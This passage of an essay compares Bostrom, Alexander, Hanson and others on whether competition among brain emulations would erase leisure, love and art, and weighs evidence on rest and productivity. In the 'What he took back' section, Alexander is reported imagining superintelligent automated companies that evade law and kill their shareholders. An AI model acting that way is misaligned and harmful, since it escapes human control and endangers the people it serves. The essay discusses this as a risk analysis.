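For Bostrom, the existential disaster would be competition permanently destroying or crowding out most of what people value. It might leave no conscious beings, or conscious workers who do nothing but toil, or eudaemonic agents with a small fraction of what they could have had. He wrote that whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon "seems to make no fundamental moral difference", so a world whose only people were emulations could be a good one if they were conscious and led worthwhile lives. He also thought many fitness-maximizers could be useful to eudaemonic agents, as other species are to humans, so he did not want to get rid of them all. Only those that reduced the room left for eudaemonic life would be a threat.

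Assadi calls the possible existential risk from this kind of competition "value erosion", a term the political scientist Allan Dafoe coined. He argues that value erosion could be an existential catastrophe even if the future kept some value, because the best future could be many times better than a merely good one. He also says it would be strange to assume that whatever wins in competition is always best.

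Bostrom is much surer of some parts of the argument than of others.

| Claim | Bostrom's position |
|---|---|
| Past progress gives good grounds for trusting evolution | Rejects it |
| Unrestrained competition would by default remove what people value | Doesn't know; in 2004 he saw no strong reason for or against |
| If fitness-maximizers are more efficient and nobody restrains them, eudaemonic agents lose ground | Asserts it, as a consequence of his assumptions |
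| The eudaemonic agents would then die out | Uncertain; alliances or property rights might save them |
| Survival with a shrinking share would be a disaster | Asserts it in 2004, because of the lost opportunity |
| Emulated workers would be miserable | Doesn't know; they might be very happy |
| A world without conscious beings would lose almost all value | Asserts it |

Bostrom's firm claims are mostly about what would follow from certain assumptions, or about how bad an outcome would be. He is agnostic about whether it will happen. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, part of the same chapter, Bostrom (2014) wrote of one pessimistic hypothesis that "we do not know that it is not so". He added that if anxious or sullen workers turned out to be the most productive, the world would fall far short of what had been possible. It might also be bad in itself, possibly far worse than the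 poverty of earlier centuries.

The difference matters when comparing these futures with extinction. Suppose the best possible future is worth 100 and an empty universe is worth 0. A world of mildly contented drudges might be worth 2, which loses 98 per cent of the possible value but is still better than extinction. A world of miserable workers might be worth minus 50, which is worse than extinction. The all-work scenario in the 2004 paper shows at most that we could miss out on a better future. Whether the workers' lives would be worse than no life at all depends on how they feel. Bostrom also allowed that joyful eagerness might be the most productive state, in which case the emulation era could be "quite paradisiacal".

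His argument therefore gives no probability for the bad outcome. Someone who puts the chance at 1 per cent can agree with someone who puts it at 60 per cent that nobody knows it won't happen. With so much at stake, even a 1 per cent chance might justify precautions, but it would be a poor reason to expect a catastrophe. Assadi, who is similarly cautious, thinks it would be a serious mistake to rule out a future shaped more by competition than by choice, and he leaves open how good or bad that future would be.

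## Alexander's view: workers altered until only work remains

Alexander wrote the blog post *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* in July 2014, while reading *Superintelligence*, about the book's chapter on multipolar outcomes. He was far more confident than Bostrom, and "pretty sure" that if digital minds lived in Malthusian competition and could edit themselves and one another, they would lose everything that didn't directly raise output, including love, family, art and hobbies. He thought this would follow necessarily, and he had told Hanson that it was crazy to be relaxed about such a future.

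Alexander noticed that Bostrom hedged a lot, but suspected that Bostrom privately agreed with him. In the book, Bostrom said only that nobody could rule out such outcomes.

Alexander was predicting what competition would do to minds if it continued, but he thought a singleton more likely than a world of many competitors. He also warned readers that the second half of the post, about new forms of life emerging inside the economy, was crackpottery that he should have written as science fiction.

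### The argument in 2014

In this post, the losses come mainly through selection. An agent might earn less than it could for a while because of some principle, but only if it started with an advantage, which rivals would eventually copy or wear down. Alexander imagined a few such agents still appearing during the first million years, and none after that.

His essay *Meditations on Moloch*, from the same month, applies the idea to competition in general. When people compete for one thing, someone may find a way to get more of it by giving up something else they value. Those who make the sacrifice prosper, and the others have to copy them or disappear. In the end everyone has made the sacrifice and nobody is ahead. Alexander calls this process Moloch, after a god to whom worshippers were said to sacrifice children. One of his examples is an island of rats that make art. Once the island is full,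 a sect that gives up art to spend more time looking for food will outbreed the artists.

Alexander thought physical limits were one of the few things holding this process back. A slave owner who denies his slaves food and sleep soon gets less work out of them, so beyond some point cruelty is unprofitable. But a stimulant could reduce the need for sleep, and a sedative could calm slaves too distressed to work well. Emulations might have hardly any such limits, and those able to rewrite their own code could remove even their wish for what they had lost. The essay presents competition between emulated humans as one of two possible end points of history, along with a superintelligent AI that pursues some arbitrary goal.

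*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, objects that the essay seems to assume completely selfish behaviour, and argues that niceness could win if people were only 95 per cent selfish. The objection is fair for human societies, where nobody can choose the whole population, but weaker for an emulation economy, where employers could choose which minds to copy and perhaps edit out any remaining unselfishness.

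### Accepting the forecast but not the calm

Two years later, in *Book Review*, Alexander retold Hanson's account of emulation society at length and with few objections. Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em* that Alexander had accepted nearly all of it, and that they disagreed about how likely such a society was and how good it would be.

Alexander understood why Hanson wasn't alarmed. The workers would have clean virtual homes, enough to eat, little crime and plenty of jobs, and most would be copies of people who liked working hard. He answered that the contented, drugged society in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* has most of this too, and that such novels are disturbing because people want more from life than material security.

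He also suspected that Hanson had kept the workers human because human characters are easier to write about. *Star Wars* likewise has human pilots flying the rebels' galaxy-crossing fighters, though real air forces were already moving towards drones. Hanson's emulations fall in love, form clans and go on holiday. Alexander thought this made the book fascinating and "probably wrong". If emulations arrived at all, he expected employers to drug and alter them until they were effectively inhuman.

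### Three alterations

The alterations Alexander imagined were mind tweaks, small deliberate changes to an emulation, comparable to a drug or brain surgery. Hanson assumed brains would still be poorly understood, so nobody could usefully reorganise an emulation beyond "a limited set of tweaks". Alexander accepted this for the sake of argument. He thought early brain engineers would be like someone who knows nothing about web design but can usually work out how to change a page's background colour.

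But he expected even crude tweaks to be much stronger than today's drugs. A pill affects the whole body, while a tweak could change only one small region of the brain. Research would also be faster. An experimenter could make thousands of copies of one mind, alter half of them, and restore any damaged copies from a backup. Since the copies would start out identical, even a small effect would be easy to detect.

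Hanson had suggested one of these tweaks himself. Emulations don't need sex to reproduce, and sex takes time and attention, so he thought they might suppress their sexual desire, perhaps with a switch to turn it back on. He said many of the most productive workers might accept this. Alexander, a psychiatrist, expected the change about ten minutes after the emulation era began, and pointed out that a high enough dose of the antidepressant Paxil already has this effect.

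Alexander then considered permanent stimulants. Drugs such as Adderall help people concentrate, and their main drawbacks are addiction and harm to health. Neither matters much for a worker who has no body and whose employer can restore an earlier version. Alexander saw no reason for an employer to let anyone work without stimulants. He mentioned a song by Zack Davis in which an emulation that drafts contracts starts to wonder about philosophy and risks termination as a result. Alexander thought the employer would increase its dose instead.

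His most disturbing example was wireheading, or stimulating the brain's reward system directly. Surgeons can already do this in an expensive operation, but in an emulation it would take a line of code. Alexander remarked that Hanson's book about emulated minds never used the word. Workers who controlled their own reward systems would no longer need leisure to enjoy themselves. If their employer had control instead, work could be the only thing they found rewarding. Alexander considered this more abject than slavery, presumably because a slave can still want to be free. Combined with stimulants, wireheading could produce people who never thought, or wanted to think, about anything except their current task.

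Moral objections might not prevent this. Hanson himself expects little regulation, and even if 99 per cent of people found such treatment horrifying, employers could copy the 1 per cent who didn't mind.

Deliberate tweaking also makes Alexander's 2014 argument more relevant to Hanson's forecast. Selection that takes a million years to eliminate the last exceptions would hardly matter in an era that lasts one or two calendar years, but an employer who can edit workers directly doesn't have to wait for it.

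All three examples build on effects that doctors can already produce, so they need little more brain science than Hanson allowed. They show only that such changes are possible, and employers would also need to find them profitable. People who take Paxil or Adderall still have friends, opinions and hobbies, so employers would need much more powerful tweaks to produce workers who, as Alexander put it, could no more fall in love than a car could eat hay. Of his three examples, only control of the reward system seems strong enough.

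### The battery company

Alexander saw these workers as a step towards what he called the ascended economy, an economy that grows with no people left to benefit from it. He took the idea from his reading of the philosopher Nick Land, though he warned that he might have misunderstood him. Alexander considered this future a dystopia, although by his account Land welcomes it.

Alexander gives the example of a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants technology to improve human life, the workers want to support their families, and the chief executive wants a large yacht. A suburban mother buys one of the cars to drive her child to soccer practice. The company exists to make a profit, but its profits and products serve all these people's purposes.

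Now suppose the company replaces its workers with robots, its inventor with a program that searches for better designs, and its chief executive with a superintelligent business program. Each decision makes it more profitable. Only the shareholders and the drivers still connect it to anything people want. Then banks that lend only to increase their own value replace the shareholders. The drivers disappear too, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials.

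If every company changed in the same way, mines would supply factories that built robots to dig more mines. The economy could keep growing and might even spread to other planets, but nobody would benefit. Alexander compared it to a strategy game in which players gather resources to build weapons and use the weapons to conquer territory with more resources.

Alexander imagined a spectrum with the present economy at one end and the ascended economy at the other. Hanson's emulations are partway along it because they have lost their biological bodies and the ordinary way of having children. Emulations with no leisure are further along than those with some. Fully tweaked emulations are almost at the far end, and he saw "almost no interesting difference" between a world of such workers and one run entirely by machines. The workers would resemble humans only in outline, and he wasn't sure what it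 would mean to call them conscious.

The comparison combines two changes that could happen separately. The tweaks affect workers, while the battery company also loses its owners and customers. Even if no worker could want anything but work, the economy could still provide its biological owners with yachts and cheeseburgers. It would be ascended in Alexander's sense only if those owners disappeared too.

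### What he took back

Many readers doubted that an economy could lose its customers, and Alexander answered them in a second post, *Ascended Economy?* (2016). He admitted that he had "probably" gone too far, but he still thought that software could take over management and investment as well as labour. His example was the DAO, a leaderless investment fund on the Ethereum network that allocated money according to its members' votes. He thought that robot companies might eventually have robot workers and robot investors.

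But he now argued that such companies would normally continue to serve people. The first companies have to sell to humans, because there are no other customers. Later companies can supply those companies, and so on, but the demand always starts with a human. Similarly, if one company owns another, someone must own the first, and Alexander thought the chain would always end with human shareholders. He wasn't certain, and asked his readers whether this was right.

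An economy could still stop serving people by accident. Suppose a steel company accepts mining robots as payment, and a company that makes mining robots accepts steel. The two could keep supplying each other forever, filling the universe with steel and robots that nobody wanted. Alexander said he didn't know enough to judge whether a whole economy could form such a loop. His closest real example was a pair of pricing algorithms that reacted to each other until a book on fly genetics cost more than $20 million. But that loop only changed a price. The steel and robot companies would have to keep finding ore and energy, and would probably have to compete for them with companies whose customers had money.

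Long supply chains might also drift away from human needs. If a hundred layers of companies stood between a mine and a human customer, and each slightly misread what the next wanted, the mine could end up doing something very odd. For illustration, if each layer wasted 1 per cent of its effort and the losses compounded, only about 37 per cent of the effort would benefit the customer. Alexander mentioned proposals to build floating platforms halfway between New York and London so that traders could profit from tiny delays in financial data, and he wasn't sure whose needs that would serve.

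Without such accidents, a few billion people would own an almost unimaginably large economy. Alexander pictured them ordering glacier water from Pluto because they couldn't think of anything better to buy. He thought this would be a really good outcome, at least temporarily, if governments or charities gave every citizen some shares.

Alexander now mainly feared that nobody could control the companies. An automated ride-hailing service might take payment in Bitcoin and pay strangers to run its software, so the police would have no office to close. An automated company would have no ethics except those its programmers managed to give it. If it became superintelligent, it could find a loophole in any law, and it might kill its shareholders while pursuing what it understood as shareholder value. Regulating business would then require solving what Alexander called the problem of Friendly AI,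 which is how to give a powerful AI goals that are good for people.

Alexander didn't expect even this version to happen. He thought a superintelligence would probably emerge in a laboratory before anyone could build an economy around it. He would expect an ascended economy only if Hanson was right that AI is hard, that no intelligence explosion is near and that growth will be fast, but wrong that human-like minds will do much of the work. He therefore leaves emulations out of the second post. In it he weakens his claim that economic growth naturally leaves people behind, but he doesn't withdraw his prediction about what employers would do to emulations if they had them.

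### Defending "provincial and arbitrary" values

The hardest case for Alexander is Hanson's own scenario, before any drastic changes, in which people happily work eighteen hours a day because employers have selected those who enjoy it. He admitted it was hard to object to on utilitarian grounds. In *Age of Em Criticism*, Hanson said Alexander gave this world a low moral value even though he saw it as full of happy, complex creatures. Alexander also agreed with Hanson that our ancestors would be as horrified by the present as some of us are by a future of emulations.

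Alexander found it infuriating when people argued that we should approve in advance of whatever our descendants come to value. They reasoned that our ancestors were wrong to oppose racial equality, so we would be wrong to oppose the next change. He thought they were imagining only values slightly more progressive than their own. As evidence he described a science fiction story set in an ordinary future of starships and alien confederations, except that rape was legal and people considered opposition to it bigotry. Readers were furious with the author for even imagining this, but anyone who approved of all future values would have to approve of these too.

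He then asked whether someone could admit that their values were "provincial and arbitrary" and still make any sacrifice to defend them. He didn't argue for an answer, though he clearly hoped it was yes. *Meditations on Moloch* contains an earlier version of the thought, that we care about what we value even though evolution is indifferent to it.

The position is at least coherent. Someone who treasures friendship and music can oppose a future without them while accepting that these attachments are an accident of history. Parents similarly know that they would have loved different children if they had had them, and they love their own no less.

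But this defence gives people who don't already share Alexander's values no reason to accept it. A strict sixteenth-century Calvinist could have used the same words against a secular society with free sexual morals, and Alexander's argument includes no reason why the Calvinist should have accepted that society. If Alexander judges the outcome by his own values, it may be a catastrophe by that standard and still be a success by the standard of an emulated surgeon who loves her work. Most people alive today would probably agree with him, which would give them a motive to prevent such a future but wouldn't show that the surgeon was wrong.

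His examples of mind tweaks suggest a better argument than the one he made. If the surgeon has always loved her work and her copy is content, the copy's opinion is good evidence that its life is worth living. A worker whose employer controls its reward system would approve of whatever the employer chose, so its approval is not evidence that its life is worth living. Someone who thinks people should have some say in what they want can object to the second case without ranking leisure above work. That objection also rests on a value, but one that the Calvinist and the surgeon might both accept.

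### How bad Alexander thought it would be

Near the end of his review, Alexander wrote that, with some effort to suppress his horror, he could regard the ascended economy as "morally neutral", because its workers would either have no conscious thoughts or be permanently content. Biological humans might live comfortably on their investments in enclaves like those of the Amish, while the economy went on around them without harming them. He called this "slightly worse than a Friendly AI scenario" and much better than we have any right to expect.

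Alexander's verdict that this outcome is only slightly worse than a very good one implies that most of the possible good wasn't lost. That makes sense if what matters is mainly how the people in the enclaves live. If lost opportunities count too, as they did for Bostrom, a neutral economy that took over nearly everything would still be a disaster. Alexander didn't say which view he preferred.

He was also unsure that the enclaves would last. He wrote that humans should be able to survive "at least for a while", and two years earlier he had been much gloomier. In *Meditations on Moloch* he argued that rats competing for an island don't set aside a reserve for the rats who make art, and that competition wouldn't leave humanity a single galaxy. In the review, he relied on Hanson's argument that the law would protect human property. His follow-up post then described companies that could escape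 the law and kill their own shareholders. If that happened, there would be no enclaves, and the catastrophe would include the extinction of biological humans.

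## Hanson's defence of the emulation economy, and other reviewers' verdicts

Hanson presents himself as an expert on what an emulation economy would be like, not on whether it would be good. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he wrote that his job wasn't to make readers like such a future, only to make sure they kept important considerations in mind. Caplan complained on Econlib that Hanson would present the era favourably, claim to be only describing it when someone challenged him, and return to advocacy a few days later. Hanson does defend such an economy on moral grounds, with arguments about both how the workers would live and how we should judge descendants who are unlike us.

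### Poverty in comfortable surroundings

Hanson thinks emulations would escape most of what makes poverty miserable today. In a passage of *The Age of Em* that Caplan quotes on Econlib, he says they need not suffer hunger, exhaustion, pain, sickness, grime or sudden unexpected death. Automation would leave them mostly with jobs that are at least a little challenging. A low income would carry less shame, since nearly everyone would have one. Workers could have excellent entertainment in their free time and a comfortable, indefinite retirement once they could no longer compete. Hanson also expects little unemployment, presumably because few people would pay to run an idle copy.

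Most workers would be copies of people who like working hard, so those without leisure would hardly miss it. Hanson wrote on the book's website, "To most ems, it seems good to be an em."

Hanson also reminds readers that about a billion people still live near subsistence, as almost everyone once did. Caplan objected that a middle-class American who learned that her child would earn a subsistence wage would not feel better for hearing that a billion people, and nearly every animal in history, had managed on as little. Hanson answered that calling a fact worth remembering is different from telling people not to worry. The comparison is more useful against the view that a life at subsistence can't be worth living. Many farmers who were often hungry and ill seem to have been glad to be alive, and emulations would have low incomes without the hunger or illness.

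### Foragers, farmers and disowned descendants

Hanson expected many readers to be repelled anyway, and he compared them to parents who are thinking of disowning a child. In a passage that *Superintelligence 18* quotes at length, he accepts that some parents have deep values that a child could betray. But if a father wanted to disown his son for refusing to fight in a war, or for working for a cigarette company, Hanson would ask him whether patriotism or opposition to smoking is really one of his core values, or only an opinion he adopted because it seemed to serve something deeper. Hanson thinks the father would be wise to study his son's life and views before deciding.

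Hanson thinks whole societies have faced the same choice. Hunter-gatherers often strongly criticised the farmers who lived near them, and farmers have often criticised industrial society. He thinks many in both groups must have been tempted to disown any descendants who took up the new way of life, and that we would have advised them to look carefully at those descendants first. Emulations may differ from us as much as we differ from farmers, so Hanson gives his readers the same advice. He asks them to try to see the new era as its typical residents would, find out what those residents enjoy and take pride in, and listen to their criticisms of us.

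Hanson accepts that readers may still reject the emulation era after studying it. He says they may be right that this keeps them true to their core values, and tells them, "I cannot confidently say you are wrong". But he asks them to consider what they would be giving up. In his view, the era would contain far more creatures who thought their lives worth living and would be much better able to prevent the extinction of civilisation.

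This is good advice about how to decide, but the history behind it is weaker evidence that the descendants will turn out well. Industrial people reject the foragers' objections partly because they inherited the result, and the inheritors of almost any future would probably do the same. On Assadi's account of early farming, a forager would have been right to predict that her grandchildren would be hungrier and sicker than she was.

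Reviewers also questioned Hanson's history. Anders Sandberg, who had written a technical study of brain emulation with Bostrom, doubted his generalisations about foragers and farmers. Caplan found Shakespeare's characters and the historians of ancient Rome at least as believable as modern ones, and thought Hanson exaggerated how much people have changed. Hanson called this a tiny point on which little else in the book depended. That is true of his economic forecasts, but the argument about disowning depends more on how much people have changed. If human values have hardly changed since Roman times, then earlier generations never had to accept anything as foreign as a world of copied workers, and their example is little help in deciding whether we should.

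Hanson's advice is also difficult to put into practice, because nobody can visit an emulation as a father can visit his son. Readers can only study Hanson's description, which will not match our actual descendants if employers alter their workers as drastically as Alexander expects.

Alexander complains about people who approve of all future values in advance without considering truly offensive ones. Hanson mostly escapes this complaint, because he asks people to look at the future before judging it and leaves them free to reject it. In his *Book Review*, Alexander credited Hanson with describing a future likely to upset even people who claim that changing values never upset them. He was less sure that Hanson deserved credit for not being upset himself.

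Hanson's advice also gives no criterion for when disowning a society would be right. The typical residents of a slave-owning society might be free citizens proud of their theatre and laws. Someone who saw everything from their point of view could think well of a society that deserved to be disowned.

### Workaholics

In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson answered Alexander more personally. He placed Alexander at the forager end of a scale from foragers to farmers, and compared forager values to those of modern liberals. He thought Alexander disliked seeing civilisation move away from the foragers' way of life and didn't believe that a larger population, greater comfort and longer lives made up for it. He also thought Alexander valued leisure so highly that he couldn't see people absorbed in their work as human, conscious or of any moral value.

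Hanson found this ironic. Alexander had a demanding full-time job as a psychiatrist and still wrote frequent long essays, so he must have had little leisure himself. Hanson thought there would be demand for many copies of him in an emulation economy, pretty much as he was. Most of the people we respect and celebrate also tend to be workaholics, and Hanson couldn't believe that most of us would see no value in emulations who worked as hard as they do.

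This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks a life of work is worthless in itself, but Alexander hadn't quite said that. He wrote his harshest lines about workers whom employers had drugged and rewired, not about people who simply enjoyed long hours. Hanson doubted that employers would go that far. He expected them to repair and reuse human habits, since those habits exist because they once helped people compete, and he argued that even breaks and wandering minds make workers more productive. The two men disagree here about what would happen, though they might agree about the value of a worker who could think of nothing but the current task.

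Alexander is also an awkward example for Hanson, because his essays were not part of his job. An employer who copied him to treat patients would have little reason to pay for evenings spent reviewing books. A commenter under Hanson's post asked why emulations would have any leisure at all, if leisure means time to work on whatever they choose, whether or not it sells. A publisher might hire other copies of Alexander to write essays, though presumably on subjects that sold. When we admire a scientist who works all weekend, we may be admiring her devotion to a problem she chose, and a worker at subsistence would have less freedom to choose.

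Hanson also limited his claim to the early emulation era, the period his book covers. He couldn't see thoughtless workers being the most productive then, but he offered no "long term assurances" and said it was quite reasonable to worry about what we would lose along with what we would gain.

### Would the forecast come true?

In *My Questions For Bryan*, Hanson asked critics to judge the accuracy and scope of his forecasts, taking his assumptions as given. He didn't want them to give much weight to how likely they thought the scenario was, or to how good or bad they thought it would be.

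In his *Review of Robin Hanson’s The Age of Em*, Sandberg called the economic arguments fairly robust whatever the sociological details. He described workers who can be copied as "economic plutonium", because investors could turn capital almost directly into labour and the economy would probably grow radically. He expected readers to dispute much of the rest of the book, and thought Hanson had made too little effort to show that emulation was plausible.

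Sandberg also discussed a risk in Hanson's method. Forecasters usually describe several possible futures, while Hanson worked out a single one in great detail. Each added detail can make a story more convincing while making it less likely to be true. If a scenario contains ten independent details, each with a 90 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 35 per cent. Hanson accepted this, and put the chance of his exact scenario at much less than one in a thousand. He meant it as the centre of a cluster of similar futures. Sandberg suggested exploring the cluster by looking for the smallest changes in the assumptions that would transform the outcome, such as changes that would make each life precious again.

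In his *Book Review* on the blog Bayesian Investor, Peter McCluskey thought the scenario's probability might well be far below 50 per cent. He singled out Hanson's assumption that human-level intelligence is very hard to understand. Hanson needs this assumption because his emulations must live through many centuries of their own time before anyone redesigns them or builds a rival AI from scratch. McCluskey thought Hanson gave somewhat plausible reasons why modest improvements to emulations would change little, but expected them to convince few sceptics.

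McCluskey wanted to know how far above subsistence wages would be in the scenario. He thought Hanson hinted at something like 50 per cent rather than 1 per cent, a difference that seemed important to him. If an emulation had to work sixteen hours a day at a subsistence wage to pay for its hardware, it could work about ten minutes less with wages 1 per cent higher, and more than five hours less with wages 50 per cent higher. A reply under the review, apparently from Hanson, guessed that 10 per cent would be typical, which would save about an hour and a half.

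Caplan was much harsher, though he too accepted the mechanism behind low wages. He wrote on Econlib that the Malthusian model had failed for centuries as an account of biological humans but "finally comes into its own" once people can copy minds. He would grant a 1 per cent chance of emulations within a century. If they did arrive, he thought the chance that the world economy would start doubling every month was one in a million, at a generous estimate.

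Caplan's main objection was that employers would copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life who would serve without complaint. If so, he wrote on Econlib (2016), at least 90 per cent of Hanson's details were wrong. Compared with what professors of social science might have produced, he ranked the book at the 20th percentile for accuracy and at the 99th or higher for the number of forecasts.

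Hanson then challenged Caplan to check randomly chosen pages. According to *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson's account of the result, Caplan picked 23 quotations and lowered his estimate of the share that was wrong to 80 per cent. Hanson set aside four that he thought Caplan had misread, had declined to judge or had disputed only over the meaning of a word. Caplan disagreed with 12 of the remaining 19, or 63 per cent. Half of those disagreements came from his belief in robot-like workers, and without them the figure fell to 31 per cent.

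Hanson had some evidence for his view. Men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, and we still recognise them as people much like us. The most productive people Hanson knew were not remotely robot-like. He asked Caplan for studies showing that robot-like workers were the best at modern jobs, and Caplan referred him to research on the economics of slavery. Hanson read it and reported in *Caplan Debate Status* that he still could find no reason to expect workers without human personalities.

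Many of Hanson's economic forecasts would hold even if Caplan were right about personality. Hanson pointed out that even if workers were docile, copying would still lower wages and short-lived copies would be no less useful. His moral defence is more vulnerable to Caplan's objection. He invites readers to learn what emulations enjoy and take pride in, but workers of the kind Caplan describes might have very little enjoyment or pride.

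### Would the outcome be bad?

McCluskey came closest to sharing Hanson's calm. He thought most emulations would be comfortable, and he objected when Hanson seemed to suggest that they deserved charity because they were poor, since one could just as plausibly call them rich people with high living expenses. He thought Hanson might have been hinting at a more interesting argument, that donors could increase the number of happy minds more cheaply by funding emulations than by helping today's poor. At Alexander's illustrative price of $100 a year, a $5,000 donation would pay for fifty years of an emulation's life. McCluskey said this argument deserved more respect and more detailed analysis. He didn't judge the era good or bad, but he thought it valuable to ask how comfortable we should be with it and how we could improve on it.

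Sandberg also gave no direct verdict on the emulation era, but he worried about what might follow it. He cited Alexander's ascended economy as a potentially more terrifying force than a merely Malthusian world, and thought it could lead to some of the futures in Bostrom's 2004 paper, in which whatever gives humanity its value disappears. He called these "axiological existential threats" (axiology is the study of value). Like Bostrom, he presented this as a possibility. He added that nobody yet has good tools for analysing such futures, and that economists might have little useful to say about them.

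Caplan judged the outcome almost entirely by its effect on biological humans. In a summary on Econlib (2016), he called Hanson's scenario "very bright" because humans would become immensely prosperous. The lives of emulations would be "hard, if not hellish" if they were conscious, but he doubted that they would be. He argued on Econlib (2016) that if they only simulated feelings, any claim about their welfare was nonsense, and preferring trillions of them to a world with humans could be the greatest moral error ever made. He expected employers to choose emulations too docile to threaten anyone, so he hoped the era would come, though he thought it "astronomically unlikely".

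The disagreement between Caplan and Hanson over value became clearest when Caplan asked Hanson on Econlib (2016) to rate three scenarios from 0 for hell to 10 for paradise. The scenarios were the present Earth, the emulation era as Hanson had described it, and the same era if humans died out within a year. Hanson took the scale to cover the value of the entire future. He gave a 2 to humanity continuing without any AI until it died out naturally, a 5 to reaching the emulation era, and a 4.9 to reaching it and losing all biological humans a year later. Caplan, who reported the answers there, was appalled. He said that human extinction would be the worst thing that had ever happened, and that even an infinite population of emulations wouldn't make up for it.

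Hanson objected in the comments that a drop from 5 to 4.9 would be a huge harm if the future was hugely valuable. The arithmetic supports him. If 0 stands for an empty future and 10 for one with a million billion good lives, a tenth of a point is worth ten trillion lives, more than a thousand times the number of people alive today. But the same scores imply that the loss of humanity matters one-thirtieth as much as whether an emulation era happens at all. Anyone who accepts that ratio must already believe that emulations' lives count. Hanson thought it bizarre to deny this because of the atoms a creature is made of, while Caplan thought the burden of proof lay with people who believed that software could feel.

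Hanson's 5 also depends on what happens afterwards. He explained that civilisation would by then have "decent chances to continue further", so he values the era partly for what it could lead to. Yet he expects it to last only a year or two of calendar time, and he told Caplan that he could say little about what might follow, even if humans survived it. His defence of the workers' lives could be right for that whole period, which the fastest workers would experience as thousands of years, but it would not answer Bostrom's fear of a permanent loss.

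## Whether competition would remove leisure, love and art

Hanson expects early emulations to take breaks, make friends and fall in love, because people with these habits work well. Bostrom thinks nobody can be confident that such habits would remain productive, and Alexander expects employers to get rid of the habits. All three assume that under enough competition, a habit that costs more than it earns won't last.

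The argument that competition would remove leisure, love and art has three premises: emulations differ in how much of their time they work, copies inherit these differences, and earnings pay for more copies. If all three hold and time off earns nothing, the emulations who take the least leisure will make up a growing share of the population, even if no individual starts working more.

The first premise needs only a few people who would happily give up leisure to get ahead, and Bostrom assumes that some are alive now. The second is more likely to hold for emulations than for animals, whose young only partly resemble them. Bostrom points out that an operator could check an emulation's copy against the original several times before running it. The third is less certain, because an emulation who controlled her own wages could spend them on something other than copies. But if lenders and employers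 choose whom to copy, they will choose whoever earns the most, and the emulation's own wishes will matter little.

Suppose two lines of emulations start with equal numbers and each grows at a rate proportional to the time it works. One line never stops working, while the other spends a tenth of its time on leisure. When the first has doubled 100 times, the second has doubled 90 times. The first is then 2^10, or 1,024, times as large as the second, whose share of the total has fallen from a half to about 0.1 per cent, even though its numbers have grown enormously.

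When wages are close to subsistence, leisure can end a line as well as slow its growth. Suppose a full-time worker earns 10 per cent more than the rent on her hardware. If she took a tenth of her working time off, she would earn only 99 per cent of the rent (0.9 × 1.10) and couldn't afford to keep running.

By the same arithmetic, competition favours leisure if it improves work enough. A line that works nine-tenths of the time breaks even if its hourly output is 11 per cent higher. If the time off raised hourly output by 20 per cent, the line would produce 8 per cent more in total than a rival that never rested. It would double 108 times while the rival doubled 100 times, and end up 256 times as large. Competition would then eliminate the emulations who never rested. But it would still penalise any further leisure that reduced total output, and it would favour a short nap over an evening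 with friends if both refreshed workers equally well.

### What rest does for output

In a passage that *Book Review* quotes, Hanson says that mental fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1 per cent a minute and that rest restores about 1 per cent a minute. Workers therefore need to rest for roughly a tenth of the day, with breaks not much more than an hour or two apart.

On these figures, an hour of work lowers performance by 6 per cent, and six minutes of rest restores it. A worker who takes a six-minute break after every hour produces about 88 per cent of what she would if she never tired, counting the breaks as lost time. If she worked for ten hours without stopping and fatigue kept building at the same pace, she would average only 70 per cent, so breaks would increase her output over a full day.

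Recent research gives stronger evidence that breaks improve how people feel than that they raise output. *Give me a break!* (Albulescu, Macsinga and colleagues, 2022) combined results from 22 groups, 2,335 people in all, on breaks of up to ten minutes. The breaks made people more energetic and less tired by about a third of a standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. The average effect on performance was less than half as large, and too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Breaks seemed to help with creative and clerical tasks, although the clerical result came from only two studies. They did not clearly help with demanding mental tasks, which many emulations would presumably do. Longer breaks helped performance more, and Albulescu and colleagues suggest that recovery from very draining work may take over ten minutes. The University of Queensland's *Microbreaks key to boosting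 energy and motivation at work, study finds* (2026) also links short breaks to energy and motivation, when workers combine them with other ways of managing their energy.

The argument that selection would preserve rest requires the gain from a break to exceed the value of the lost working time. Schubert and Wang (2025), in *Self-Detrimental Avoidance of Rest*, tested this with 832 online workers in South Africa, who did a tiring attention task in five ten-minute segments. The researchers made some of them rest during the third segment, whatever they had said they preferred. These workers earned 23 per cent more in the last two segments than those who had worked through, enough to make up for the missed segment.

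But the later segments also paid more. If every segment had paid the same, a 23 per cent gain in two of them would not have made up for losing a whole one. The benefit would have had to last about 43 minutes to make up for it, and the experiment measured only the next 20.

Only 19 per cent of the workers had wanted to rest, and most of the others said they were trying to earn as much as possible. Schubert and Wang also found that people with a strong work ethic were less likely to choose a break. Employers who copied the keenest workers might therefore get people who rested too little, at least until a competitor found a better schedule.

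*The Economic Consequences of Increasing Sleep Among the Urban Poor* (Bessone, Rao and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial with 452 adults in data-entry jobs in Chennai, India. Workers offered a half-hour afternoon nap became more productive, but not by enough to make up for the working time they lost. They earned slightly more than people who took an ordinary break, but less than people who worked through. MIT Sloan puts the productivity gain at 2.3 per cent, whereas half an hour is about 6 per cent of an eight-hour day. The researchers also helped people sleep about 27 minutes longer at night. Experts had predicted that an extra half-hour would raise output by 7 per cent, but the researchers found no detectable effect on productivity.

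Two small studies of breaks in particular jobs also had different results. In *Influence of Intraoperative Active and Passive Breaks in Simulated Minimally Invasive Procedures*, breaks neither improved nor worsened performance at any of six simulated surgical tasks, although most participants felt they had performed better physically. Li, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Physiological and Psychological Fatigue on Work Efficiency*, found that parcel sorters needed seven or eight minutes to recover from half an hour of work. If they rested that long after every half hour, breaks would take up about a fifth of their day, twice Hanson's figure. But the study covered only 15 sorters, who were lifting boxes, so it is weak evidence about office work.

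Hanson's figure of a tenth of the day is therefore a reasonable guess for some jobs, but he overstates the evidence in *Alexander on Age of Em* by calling the productivity gains from breaks "robust". The experiments also tested only very limited kinds of rest, such as napping, stretching or listening to a relaxation recording. Even the favourable results give an employer no reason to pay for time a worker spends writing a novel or seeing friends.

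### Resting one copy and working the others

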